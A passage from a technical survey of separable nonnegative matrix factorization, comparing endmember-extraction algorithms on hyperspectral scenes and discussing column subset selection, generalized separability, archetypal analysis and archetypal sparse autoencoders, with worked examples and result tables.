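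N-FINDR, which Winter published in 1999, searches for the r pixels that span the simplex of largest volume. It starts with any r pixels, tries replacing each with every other pixel, and keeps a replacement if it increases the volume, stopping when none does. In the running example, suppose it starts with w1, the midpoint of w1 and w2, and the centre. These points span a sixth of the area of the true triangle. Replacing the midpoint with w2 raises this to a third, and replacing the centre with w3 gives the whole triangle.

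Vertex component analysis (VCA) picks one pixel per round:

1. Find the r-dimensional subspace that best fits the data.
2. Draw a random direction in it and remove the components along the pixels already picked.
3. Pick the pixel whose inner product with this direction has the largest absolute value.

SPA differs only in the selection rule, since it picks the longest residual.

### The risk in a random direction

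Suppose noise of length 0.1 pushes the midpoint in the running example straight outwards from the side between w1 and w2. For most directions VCA can draw, one of the three corners still has the largest inner product. But if the direction is almost perpendicular to that side, w1 and w2 have nearly the same inner product, and the shifted midpoint has a slightly larger one. VCA draws such a direction in its first round about 2% of the time. It then returns a point 2.1 away from the nearest basis vector, which is 21 times the noise. SPA always picks w1 first, because w1 has length 4 and the shifted midpoint only 3.0.

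Reducing the noise makes this failure less frequent but does not reduce the error. With noise of length 0.001, VCA picks the midpoint in about one run in 4,500, and the error is still 2.1. VCA therefore cannot have a guarantee like SPA's, where the error is always at most a fixed multiple of the noise. More generally, Nadisic and colleagues point out that if noise moves a data point outside the true convex hull, VCA has a nonzero probability of picking it.

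VCA has a probabilistic guarantee because it is the special case of subset smoothing in which each group contains one column. The noise measure in the guarantee is here the largest singular value of the whole noise matrix, which grows with the number of pixels.

A single unlucky direction affects PPI less because PPI combines results from many directions. With 10,000 skewers, the midpoint shifted by 0.1 would occupy about 240 of the 20,000 ends, far fewer than the average corner. However, a true corner that barely protrudes also gets a low count, so a threshold that removes the mixture may also remove a material.

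### Results on standard scenes

Most comparisons use a few small scenes. Samson (95 by 95 pixels) shows soil, trees and water, and Jasper Ridge (100 by 100) shows soil, trees, water and a road. Urban is an aerial image of Copperas Cove, Texas, from October 1995, with pixels 2 metres wide. The usual measure of accuracy is the spectral angle between the estimated and reference spectra, which ignores differences in brightness.

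*Interpretable Hyperspectral Unmixing Framework with Fixed Endmember Prior and Structured Residual Refinement* (Guan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports the average angle in degrees. Mizutani's scores use mean-subtracted spectra and a scale on which 100 points equal 180 degrees, so the two measures are not directly comparable. Guan and colleagues also assume four materials in Urban, while Mizutani assumes six. The SPA row uses Guan and colleagues' figures for ATGP, which is equivalent to SPA.

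| Method | Samson (degrees) | Jasper Ridge (degrees) | Urban (degrees) | Samson (points) | Jasper Ridge (points) | Urban (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version of PPI | 20.5 | 25.3 | 31.0 | – | – | – |
| N-FINDR | 4.0 | 12.2 | 25.6 | – | – | – |
| VCA | 4.9 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| SPA | 22.0 | 18.5 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 17.8 |
| SPA with ellipsoid preprocessing | – | – | – | 2.6 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
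| Minimum-volume fitting | – | – | – | 11.9 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Linear program on reduced data | – | – | – | 3.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

Although SPA has a guarantee, it was not more accurate than VCA on every image. In both studies, VCA was far more accurate on Samson and SPA was somewhat more accurate on Jasper Ridge. Ellipsoid preprocessing fixed SPA's poor accuracy on Samson but helped little on the other two scenes, where the linear program did best and minimum-volume fitting came second.

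On Urban, all four methods that Guan and colleagues tested had average errors of about 25 degrees or more, which is too large to tell some of the scene's materials apart. *Multiplicative Errors-in-Variables Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026) gives the angle between the scene's reference spectra for grass and trees as 14.7 degrees, and between those for asphalt and metal as 7.0 degrees.

The results also depend on how the image is prepared. Pan and colleagues found an 11% error in the basis vectors for SPA on Samson, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 7 degrees, compared with 22 degrees in the table. SPA is deterministic, so the difference must come from how the data were prepared or from the reference spectra.

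Pan and colleagues also compared the estimated maps of each material with reference maps, using a similarity index on which 1 is a perfect match. SPA scored 0.94 on Samson, 0.53 on Jasper Ridge and 0.35 on Urban. Their convex model scored 0.99, 0.94 and 0.71.

Estimates are harder to score on Cuprite, a mining area in Nevada, because it contains many similar minerals. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues estimated that its signal occupies 18 dimensions and found that the signal-to-noise ratio falls gradually towards one across them. This is a sign that W is badly conditioned. Researchers compare estimates with laboratory spectra and with a geological map, and the two comparisons can disagree. In *MiSiSUn* (2026), one method matched the laboratory spectrum of the mineral chalcedony well but produced a less convincing map of it than MiSiSUn, a minimum-volume method that uses a spectral library.

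### How often the assumption holds

According to Pan and colleagues, a hyperspectral image typically has about 100 near-pure pixels per material. Mizutani's counts for Jasper Ridge are consistent with this but vary widely between materials. About 1,770 pixels of trees, 1,430 of water, 490 of soil and 90 of road are within 5 points (9 degrees) of their reference spectrum. The road is narrow, so few pixels fit inside it. At a stricter threshold of 2 points, Samson has more than 1,000 pixels each of soil and trees but only about nine of water.

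*Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023), an overview of the field, reports, however, that pure pixels are often missing for some endmembers in real applications. A small patch size is only one possible reason.

**Intimate mixtures.** In soil or rock, grains of different minerals lie so close together that light passes from one to another before it reaches the camera. The linear model then fails, since the reflectance of the mixture is no longer the average of the minerals' reflectances. Pixels would have to be smaller than the grains to be pure. *Spectral Unmixing Comparison with Sparse, Iterative and Mixed Integer Programming Models* (2025) describes Cuprite as a prime testing ground for such mixtures.

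Light may reflect more than once before reaching the camera, for example off a leaf and then the soil. The pixel's spectrum then includes the product of the two reflectances, which no weighted average of the leaf and soil spectra reproduces.

Two roofs of the same material can have different spectra because of age, dirt or the angle of the sun. The material then corresponds to a cluster of points instead of a single vertex, and an algorithm may select it twice. Much of this variation is only in brightness, and rescaling the spectra removes it.

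Rescaling is least reliable in shadow. In the Terrain image, Bioucas-Dias and colleagues found that bringing all pixels to a common scale multiplied them by factors from about 1/3 to 10. Projecting the pixels onto a flat surface instead changed the direction of dark pixels by 1 to 7 degrees, as much as the angle between the spectra of asphalt and metal.

Even if a material has many pure pixels, its spectrum may not be a vertex of the image's convex hull. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues consider an image that is half farmland, with two crops and bare soil, and half village, with pavement, roofs and trees. Each half has its own simplex, and a corner of one may lie inside the convex hull of the whole image. If the spectrum of bare soil were an average of the spectra of pavement, roofs and crops, every method that looks for extreme points would miss it, however many pure soil pixels the image contained.

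Mizutani's simulations estimate the total departure from the exact model. Mizutani rescaled each pixel to sum to one, took the pixels closest to the reference spectra as W, and fitted every other pixel with a weighted average of the columns of W. In l1 norm, the error of the worst pixel was 0.15 for Samson, 0.61 for Jasper Ridge and 1.15 for Urban. For data scaled in this way, the explicit noise limits for the linear-programming methods cannot exceed about 0.11, whatever the basis vectors are. So none of these guarantees covers any of the three scenes, even Samson, where several methods work well. However, a single odd pixel can determine the worst-pixel error, so it is a poor guide to the error of a typical pixel.

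### Images without pure pixels

When there are no pure pixels, SPA and N-FINDR still return r columns that span a large volume, but every column is a mixture. Suppose there are three materials and the pixels include every mixture in which no material exceeds 80%. The largest triangle N-FINDR can find has 52% of the area of the triangle formed by the pure spectra. If the basis vectors are perpendicular and equally long, SPA's triangle has 48%. In both cases, each estimated spectrum contains 20% of another material. A longer search would not help, because the pure spectra are not in the data. *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2015) cites a proof that methods based on the largest inscribed simplex can never be exact without pure pixels.

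Minimum-volume fitting finds the smallest simplex that encloses the data, and the corners of that simplex need not be pixels. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, worked out how much purity the method needs. They measure a pixel's purity by the length of its weight vector, which is 1 for a pure pixel and 1/√r for an equal mixture of all r materials. If there is no noise and the convex hull of the data contains every possible mixture with a purity of at most p, for some p above 1/√(r−1), then the smallest enclosing simplex is unique and its corners are the endmembers.

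If the pixels fill the whole simplex except for its corners, so that no material makes up more than a fraction t of any pixel, this condition reduces to t > 2/r. With three materials, the purest pixels must each be more than two thirds one material, and with ten materials, more than a fifth. With two materials, t would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, and Lin and colleagues proved that the method does need pure pixels in this case. For larger r it can do without them, but for each material some pixels must contain none of it, because these pixels determine where the simplex's faces lie.

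Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared N-FINDR and VCA with two minimum-volume methods on simulated images with five minerals, 5,000 pixels and moderate noise.

| Simulated pixels | N-FINDR and VCA | Minimum-volume methods |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, with pure pixels | very good | very good |
| Evenly spread, without pure pixels | somewhat worse | good |
| No material above 80% of a pixel | much worse | good |
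| All pixels heavily mixed | unacceptable | unacceptable |

In the last case, no pixels lie near the faces, so the smallest enclosing simplex is smaller than the true one. The usual alternative is then a statistical model of how the weights are distributed.

Minimum-volume fitting requires finding the smallest simplex, which is NP-hard in general, and a few noisy pixels outside the true simplex can enlarge the estimated simplex considerably. Some versions therefore penalise pixels that fall outside instead of forbidding them, which adds a parameter to tune. In Mizutani's comparison, minimum-volume fitting beat plain SPA on all three scenes, although Mizutani tuned its penalty parameter for the best score on each image. On Samson, minimum-volume fitting was much less accurate than VCA or SPA with ellipsoid preprocessing.

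Comparing the two kinds of simplex gives a rough test for pure pixels that needs no reference spectra. If pure pixels exist and noise is low, the largest inscribed simplex and the smallest enclosing one nearly coincide. In the example with three materials and a limit of 80%, the inscribed simplex would be only about half as large as the enclosing one. A large gap can also come from outliers, so it justifies inspecting the pixels near the corners but does not prove that none are pure.

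When a reference map exists, analysts can test for purity directly. *Multiplicative Errors-in-Variables Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* counts a pixel of Urban as pure if the map assigns at least 99% of it to one class. The analysis first merges asphalt with metal and grass with trees, so a pixel that is half grass and half tree counts as pure.

### Judging separability in a new kind of data

In imaging, the best argument for pure columns uses information that isn't in the matrix. Analysts know the width of a pixel and roughly the size of a roof or a lake, so they can predict which materials will have pure pixels before running any algorithm. For a new kind of data, a comparable argument would have to explain, for each basis vector, why some samples should contain only that vector. Each vector needs its own explanation because pure samples can be much rarer for some than for others. A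 scene can have over a thousand near-pure pixels of water and fewer than a hundred of road.

A low reconstruction error is weak evidence of separability. Guan and colleagues ran their full method with the endmembers from each of the four searches they compared. The method adds a flexible term to fit whatever the endmembers cannot, and with this term the reconstruction error stayed low for all four. But the estimated abundances were worse when the endmembers were badly wrong, as they were with the fast version of PPI.

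Reference spectra are better evidence if they are independent of the data, but those for the standard scenes are only partly independent. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026) describes them as manually labelled, and Mizutani replaces each one with the most similar pixel in the image so that others can reproduce the results. After this replacement, every material's reference exactly matches a pixel, so the scores cannot be used to detect a missing pure pixel.

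The estimate should also change little when the procedure changes slightly. Mizutani ran the same code for preconditioned SPA on Urban in two versions of MATLAB and got scores of 13.0 and 17.0. That difference is larger than the gap between plain SPA and SPA with ellipsoid preprocessing on the same image, so one run on one data set is not enough to rank methods or to show that the picked columns are pure.

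## Separable factorization as column subset selection

Column subset selection means choosing r columns of a matrix X that best reconstruct the others. The coefficients may be negative, so the best reconstruction of a column is its orthogonal projection onto the span of the chosen columns. The error is usually the Frobenius norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Numerical analysts have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly without assuming hidden basis vectors. Many of their results apply to SPA, even when the data are not separable.

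A CUR decomposition selects rows as well as columns. It approximates X by the product CUR, where C contains r columns of X, R contains r of its rows, and U is an r by r matrix. Cortinovis and Kressner (2019), in *Low-rank approximation in the Frobenius norm by column and row subset selection*, use U = C⁺XR⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. This U minimises the Frobenius error for the chosen C and R, but computing it requires the whole matrix. An analyst who can read only the selected rows and columns can instead set U to the inverse of the r by r block where they cross.

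### What nonnegativity adds

Separable NMF is column subset selection with nonnegative coefficients and zero error. Without the condition on the coefficients, zero error does not identify the pure columns. The running example has three dimensions, so any three linearly independent columns reconstruct it exactly, and eight of the ten possible triples are independent. One of these triples is w1, the midpoint and the centre, but it needs negative coefficients to reconstruct w2 (twice the midpoint minus w1) and w3 (three times the centre minus twice the midpoint). If the coefficients must be nonnegative, the only triple with zero error is w1, w2 and w3.

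A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the chosen columns are the basis vectors. The error is especially uninformative when the coefficients are unrestricted and r exceeds the number of dimensions m, as in superposition, because any m linearly independent columns reconstruct all the data exactly.

Separability also makes the search easier. For a general matrix, finding the columns that give the smallest Frobenius error is NP-hard. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025) list the complexity of common criteria for choosing columns in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*.

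### Pivoted QR and its worst case

QR factorization with column pivoting puts the columns of X in the order in which SPA picks them. The orthonormal columns of Q are the directions that SPA projects out, and the diagonal of the triangular factor R contains the residual lengths of the columns it picks. The running example needs no reordering, because X is already triangular, with 4, 3 and 2 on its diagonal.

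The error from choosing r columns is compared with that of the truncated SVD, which gives the best approximation of rank r. The SVD's squared error is the sum of the squared singular values of X after the first r, and no choice of r columns can do better. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (Amsel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst-case factor for pivoted QR as 2^r·√(n−r). For ten columns out of 1,000, the error could be about 32,000 times that of the SVD. Pivoted QR usually does very well in practice, and the paper lists explaining the gap between the worst case and practice as an open problem.

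*Revisiting column subset selection through the lens of submodularity* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The logarithm of the volume has diminishing returns, meaning that a column adds less to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Under suitable scaling, greedy selection therefore reaches at least 63% of the maximum logarithm. The volume itself can still be much smaller than the maximum. If the largest volume is 10^10, the guarantee is only about 10^6.3.

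A simplified version of an example by Cortinovis and Kressner shows how pivoting can choose a poor column. The data consist of one column (1.01, 0) and 100 copies of (0, 1), with r = 1. SPA picks (1.01, 0) because it is the longest, which leaves a squared error of 100. Picking (0, 1) would have left 1.02, the smallest error possible at rank one. With r = 2, both (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) are true basis vectors, and SPA would find them in two rounds. Picking (1.01, 0) is a poor choice only if the aim is to summarise the data with a single column.

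Picking the column that most reduces the remaining error avoids this mistake but can lead to another. For example, if the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.0001) and r = 2, the short third column is the best single choice by a tiny margin. This rule therefore picks it first and then one of the others, which leaves an error of about 0.01. SPA picks the first two columns, which leave an error of 0.0001.

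Swapping columns after selection removes the exponential factor. Strong rank-revealing QR swaps a chosen column for an unchosen one whenever the swap multiplies the volume by more than a set number f. *Randomized strong rank-revealing QR for column subset selection and low-rank matrix approximation* (2025) gives the resulting factor as √(1 + f²r(n−r)), which is 199 for f = 2 and ten columns out of 1,000. N-FINDR makes similar swaps in imaging, using the volume of the simplex.

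Whitening does not remove SPA's worst case. Reducing the data to r dimensions and whitening them gives a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of unit length. Running SPA on this matrix is the same as a method that Golub, Klema and Stewart published in 1976. Amsel and colleagues asked whether pivoted QR always picks well-conditioned columns from such a matrix, which would also bound the reconstruction error. The hoped-for limit on the norm of the inverse of the chosen r by r block was about √(r(n−r+1)). In *Iteris* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues used an AI research system to prove that pivoted QR can exceed this limit by more than any fixed power of r. Damle proved in 2026 that a different pivoting rule, which Bischof and Stewart had proposed independently in 1990, does satisfy a limit of √(r(n−r) + 1).

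### Choosing columns at random

Volume sampling draws a set of r columns with probability proportional to its squared volume. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give the bound

expected squared error ≤ (r + 1) × (squared error of the best rank-r approximation).

No method that returns r columns can guarantee a smaller factor for every matrix. With s columns instead of r, the factor falls to 1 + r/(s−r+1), so an approximation from 19 columns has, on average, at most twice the squared error of the best rank-10 approximation.

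Volume sampling can meet this bound without finding the basis vectors. In the running example, it always picks one of the eight independent triples, so the error is always zero. But it picks w1, w2 and w3 only 53% of the time, and otherwise at least one chosen column is a mixture.

Deshpande and Rademacher gave the first efficient algorithms for volume sampling in *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (2010). They also derived a deterministic method with the same approximation factor, but it suffers from rounding errors. Cortinovis and Kressner made it numerically stable by updating singular values instead of polynomial coefficients. Applying it to the columns and then to the rows gives a CUR decomposition whose error is at most √(2r+2) times that of the best rank-r approximation, or 4.7 times for r = 10.

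Adaptive randomized pivoting, a faster alternative, changes only the selection step of SPA on whitened data. It picks each column with probability proportional to the squared length of its residual, rather than always picking the column with the longest residual. This gives the factor r + 1 for the expected squared error.

Leverage-score sampling is simpler because it does not project anything out. The leverage score of a column is its squared length after reduction to r dimensions and whitening, and the algorithm draws columns independently with probability proportional to their scores. If every column is pure, the scores of all the copies of a basis vector add up to one, however many copies there are, so a rare material is as likely to be drawn as a common one. With ten basis vectors, it then takes 29 draws on average to see each at least once. In general, the method needs on the order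 of r log r draws, and if the data include mixed columns, many of the draws will be mixtures.

*An Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Column Subset Selection Problem* (Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas, 2008) gives an algorithm that selects exactly r columns by sampling a larger set at random and then choosing r of those deterministically. The algorithm's error is within a factor of order r√(log r) of the best rank-r error.

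| Method | Factor relative to the best rank-r error | For r = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pivoted QR (SPA) | 2^r·√(n−r) | 32,000 |
| Strong rank-revealing QR, f = 2 | √(1 + 4r(n−r)) | 199 |
| Random sampling, then selection | order r√(log r) | – |
| Volume sampling (root mean square) | √(r+1) | 3.3 |

These factors apply only to reconstruction error. SPA has the worst factor in the table, but it is the only one of these methods for which the earlier sections gave a bound on the distance from the selected columns to the basis vectors.

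### Choosing the best columns outright

The two goals come closer together if the coefficients are nonnegative and every column has to fit well. Gillis, in *Separable Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, analyses the exact combinatorial problem: choose the set J of r columns that minimises

max over j of ( min over z of ‖xj − X(:,J)z‖ ),

where the entries of z are nonnegative and sum to at most one. Hottopixx is a relaxation of this kind of choice to a linear program.

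When the noise is small, a good fit now implies that the selected set contains a column near each basis vector. The true pure columns reconstruct every data column to within 2ε, so the best set J does at least as well, including on the pure column of each basis vector wk. After allowing for the noise in that column and in J, some nonnegative combination of basis vectors, with weights that sum to at most one, lies within 4ε of wk. Let ρ be the smallest distance from a basis vector to the convex hull of the others and the origin. Moving a fraction t of the weight away from wk causes an error of at least tρ, so the combination must have at least 1 − 4ε/ρ of its weight on wk. At least one column in J must then have at least that much weight on wk.

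If ε is below ρ/8, this is more than half the weight, so each basis vector has its own column in J. That column lies within (1 + 8K/ρ)ε of wk, where K is the length of the longest basis vector. In the running example, K is 4 and ρ is 2, so the condition allows noise up to 0.25 and the error factor is 17. For SPA, the noise limit is 0.0012 and the error factor is 384. Near the 0.25 limit, however, the error bound is larger than the distances between the basis vectors. Gillis's own analysis is tight and shows that the combinatorial formulation is more robust than the greedy methods and the linear programs.

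Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for an image, because there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose six of the 94,249 pixels in Urban. Gillis therefore reports results from a local search that tries to improve the output of another algorithm. The table gives the relative reconstruction error before and after the search.

| Starting point | Urban, before | Terrain, before | Urban, after | Terrain, after |
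|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 5.6% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| SPA | 9.6% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| SNPA | 9.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| VCA | 13.1% | 18.6% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

The search removes most of the difference between the starting points, although the linear program still gives the best result on both images. The robustness theorem does not cover the local search, which may stop before finding the best set. The table does not compare the results with reference spectra, so the better fit does not necessarily mean better endmembers.

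Outliers remain a problem even for an exact solver. The faulty column (0, 0, 0, 5) is perpendicular to the rest of the running example, so any set without it has a worst-column error of at least 5. The set of w1, w2 and the faulty column has a worst-column error of 2. The best set of three therefore includes the faulty column and leaves out at least one of the three basis vectors.

### Pure in a column or in a row

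Pan and Gillis (2019), in *Generalized Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, relax separability by allowing each basis vector to have a pure row instead of a pure column. In text, each topic then needs either a document about that topic alone or an anchor word. The model is

X = CP + SR,

where C contains r1 columns of X, R contains r2 of its rows, and P and S are nonnegative weights. The total number of topics is r1 + r2.

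Like CUR, the generalized model describes a matrix using some of its own columns and rows. CUR multiplies them together, so it needs r columns and r rows for rank r, while the generalized model adds a part built from columns to a part built from rows, and each chosen column or row counts as one topic. CUR also doesn't require nonnegative factors, so any r independent columns and r independent rows reproduce a matrix of rank r exactly.

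The entries where the chosen rows and columns cross must all be zero, because a document about one topic cannot contain the anchor word of another. In the running example, we can choose columns w1 and w2 and the third row, which is zero in both columns.

The new model can be far more compact than ordinary separability. Pan and Gillis construct matrices of arbitrary size for which three columns and three rows are enough, although a separable factorization would need every column or every row. However, the factorization may not be unique. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1) has exact factorizations with two columns and one row, and with one column and two rows. The selection is unique if neither r1 + r2 columns alone nor r1 + r2 rows alone would be enough, and the only zero block of the relevant size is the one where the chosen rows and columns cross.

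Even when the selection is fixed, the weights may not be unique. In the running example, the third column, (1, 1, 2), can be a topic by itself or the sum of (0.2, 1, 2) and 0.2 times w1. Both versions use the same two columns and the same row, and both fit the rest of the data.

Pan and Gillis propose two algorithms. The first extends the linear programs by using one matrix of weights for columns and another for rows, which gives n² + m² variables. It has no recovery proof, even for low noise. The second, generalized SPA, rescales the matrix so that all columns have equal sums and all rows have equal sums. In each round it picks the longest column or row, after adjusting for their different numbers of entries, and projects it out. Generalized SPA can fail even without noise. On a 5 by 5 matrix with a single correct selection of two columns and two rows, it picks a wrong third column in place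 of one of the rows, or a wrong third row in place of one of the columns, with a reconstruction error of only 0.02%.

In tests on random 100 by 100 matrices with 20 pure columns and 20 pure rows, the convex model found all 40 at noise levels up to 48% of the data's magnitude. Generalized SPA missed a few even at low noise. Standard NMF fitted the data about as well as the convex model but did not recover the true factors.

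The results on real data are mixed. On the Yale face images, the convex model had a reconstruction error of 32%, compared with 37% for SPA applied to the rows and 40% for SPA applied to the columns. On two of the other three face collections, SPA on the rows did slightly better than the convex model. On a collection of news stories, the convex model selected four documents and 26 words, with an error of 85.6%. SPA reached 85.5% by selecting only documents or only words. The best rank-30 approximation has an error of 81.5%, so no model with 30 topics can fit these data well. The convex model selected both the word "iraq" and a document with "Iraq" in its headline, which an exact generalized factorization would not allow.

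## Archetypal analysis and basis vectors built from data points

Column selection can only return columns in the data. Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, allows any weighted average of data points to be a basis vector, called an archetype. The method approximates each data point by a weighted average of the archetypes.

### The objective

In matrix form, the task is to

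minimise ‖X − WH‖² subject to W = XB,

where B and H have nonnegative entries and each of their columns sums to one. B has n rows and r columns, and column k lists how much of each data point goes into archetype k. If the data are nonnegative, so are the archetypes, and archetypal analysis is then a form of NMF, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out.

Separable factorization is the case where each column of B has one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so each archetype is a single data point. In the running example, B would be the 3 by 3 identity matrix with two rows of zeros below it.

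Archetypal analysis reaches zero error only when the archetypes include every vertex of the data's convex hull. Zero error requires the convex hull of the archetypes to contain all the data. Every archetype is a weighted average of data points, so the archetypes' hull also lies within the data's hull. The two hulls are therefore equal and have the same vertices, all of which are archetypes.

For other data, the best archetypes may not be data points. Suppose the data are the four corners of a rectangle, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and r = 2. The best archetypes are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each the average of two corners.

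### The alternating algorithm

The objective is not convex in W and H together, but it is convex in each of them separately. The usual algorithm therefore improves them in turn:

1. Keep W fixed. For each data column, find the nearest point in the hull of the archetypes and record its weights in H.
2. Keep H fixed and update one archetype at a time. If ej is the current residual of data column j, the best position for archetype k without any constraint is wk + Σj hkj ej / Σj hkj². Move the archetype to the point of the data hull nearest to this position, then recompute the residuals before going on to the next archetype.

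The second step is exact because, as a function of wk alone, the total error is a constant plus Σj hkj² times the squared distance from wk to its unconstrained best position. The best permitted wk is therefore the point in the hull nearest that position. This step also takes more computation than the first, because the hull is built from n data points. The weights in H tend to be sparse, because the nearest point to a data column outside the hull of the archetypes lies on a face, and archetypes off that face get zero weight.

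Suppose the algorithm starts on the running example with w1, the midpoint (2.5, 1.5, 0) and w3. These reproduce every column except w2, and the best approximation of w2 from them has a weight of 0.77 on the midpoint and 0.23 on w3. The formula moves the middle archetype to (2.06, 2.11, −0.17), which is outside the data hull. The nearest point in the hull is (1.98, 2.02, 0), about two thirds of the way from w1 to w2. If the other two archetypes stay where they are, further rounds move this one all the way to w2, whereas SPA could not correct such a mistake.

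No step increases the error, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

### Boundaries, outliers and starting points

With two or more archetypes, there is a best solution in which all of them lie on the boundary of the data hull. If one archetype is in the interior, it can be moved directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. Its old position then lies between the two, so the archetypes' new hull contains their old one and no data point fits worse. With a single archetype, the best choice is the mean of the data.

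An outlier extends the boundary, and the squared error gives it a large influence. In the running example with the fourth measurement and the faulty column (0, 0, 0, 5), using w1, w2 and w3 as archetypes gives a total squared error of 30.3, all of it from the faulty column. Replacing w3 with the faulty column lowers the error to 6.1, so the objective favours the wrong set. As with SPA, removing outliers first helps.

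The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (2025) describes several options. The original method draws r data points uniformly at random, so several may lie close together. FurthestSum begins with a random point and repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance to those already chosen. The method in *Archetypal Analysis++* (2023) samples each new point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the hull of the earlier ones. It resembles adaptive randomized pivoting, with the hull in place of the span. Clustering can also supply the starting points. According to the survey, any of these methods may produce redundant archetypes.

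### Basis vectors outside the data hull

If no pixel is pure, the true basis vectors lie outside the data hull and archetypal analysis cannot reach them. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, replace the constraint with a penalty. Their estimator minimises the sum of two terms:

- the squared distances from the data points to the hull of the basis vectors, added up over the data points;
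- λ times the squared distances from the basis vectors to the hull of the data, added up over the basis vectors.

As λ goes to infinity, this becomes archetypal analysis. At λ = 0, every set of basis vectors whose hull contains the data fits equally well, so the answer is not unique. A small positive λ selects a set close to the data from those that fit well. Minimum-volume fitting has a similar aim but penalises the volume of the simplex instead of the distance of its corners from the data.

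The recovery theorem covers a version with a strict limit on the error. It minimises the distance from the basis vectors to the data hull, on condition that every data point lies within the noise level ε of the hull of the basis vectors. The theorem needs a measure of how clearly the data single out the true W. Let d(A, B) be the square root of the summed squared distances from the columns of A to the hull of B, and let X₀ be the data without noise. The uniqueness parameter α is the largest number for which

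d(W′, X₀) ≥ d(W, X₀) + α · (d(W′, W) + d(W, W′))

holds for every alternative W′ whose hull contains X₀. It lies between 0 and 1. Separable data have α = 1, and α is 0 if a different set of basis vectors is just as close to the data as the true one.

Javadi and Montanari computed α for an equilateral triangle with its corners cut off. If each cut removes less than a third of a side, the original triangle is the enclosing triangle closest to the data. At exactly a third, the data form a regular hexagon, an upside-down triangle is equally close and α is 0. With larger cuts, the upside-down triangle is closer. The estimator therefore recovers the original triangle only if the purest points are more than two thirds one basis vector, the same threshold that Lin and colleagues derived for minimum-volume fitting with three materials.

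Let μ be the radius of the largest (r−1)-dimensional ball inside the hull of the noiseless data. If ε is at most αμ/(30r√r), each true basis vector has an estimate within

(C r²√r/α) · ε, where C = 120 (σmax/μ) · max(1, κ/√r).

Here σmax is the largest singular value of W, and κ is the ratio of σmax to the smallest singular value. In the running example, μ is 0.96 and the theorem holds for noise up to 0.006, five times the limit in SPA's theorem. But the error factor is about 12,000, compared with 384 for SPA, so the bound is below 1 only if the noise is below 0.00008. The theorem is interesting mainly because it also covers data without pure columns. It applies to the exact minimum of a nonconvex problem, whereas the algorithms that Javadi and Montanari propose guarantee at most a stationary point. They initialize these algorithms with translated SPA.

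Javadi and Montanari tested the penalised version on simulated mixtures of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin, using infrared spectra with 87 measurements. Of the 250 mixtures, nine contained two substances, 11 contained three and the rest contained all four, so none was pure. The estimator recovered the four spectra accurately at low noise, while an algorithm for separable data and standard NMF did not. However, they chose λ to roughly minimise the error against the true spectra, which an analyst with real data could not do.

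### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different directions if they start from different random numbers. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to prevent this by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of activations. With hundreds of millions of activations, B would be far too large, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 centroids, the averages of the clusters that k-means finds. If C is the matrix of centroids, the directions are

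W = CB + Λ,

where the columns of B are again nonnegative and sum to one. Training changes B and leaves C fixed. In the strict form, Λ is zero. The relaxed form lets each direction move a limited distance away from the hull of the centroids.

Unlike in archetypal analysis, the weights H do not have to sum to one, so the reconstructions lie in the cone of the data instead of its convex hull. A small encoder network computes the weights and sets all but the k largest to zero, as in a standard TopK sparse autoencoder. Since only a few directions can combine, directions in the interior of the cone can be useful, and the argument that archetypes lie on the boundary no longer applies.

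Fel and colleagues trained these autoencoders on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, using activations from five image models. The table gives results for one of these models, DINOv2, with 2,000 directions. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the directions from two runs after the best one-to-one matching. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between each direction and its closest activation.

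| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Similarity to nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Autoencoder with l1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF (only H nonnegative) | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Convex NMF (W built from data points) | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The relaxed form thus appears to combine the stability of the older methods with the accuracy of a standard autoencoder. Its directions are highly similar to real activations, but they may still be impure because a centroid is an average over a whole cluster and may mix many features. The centroids worked better as candidates than four alternatives, including the vertices of the data hull after reduction to ten dimensions.

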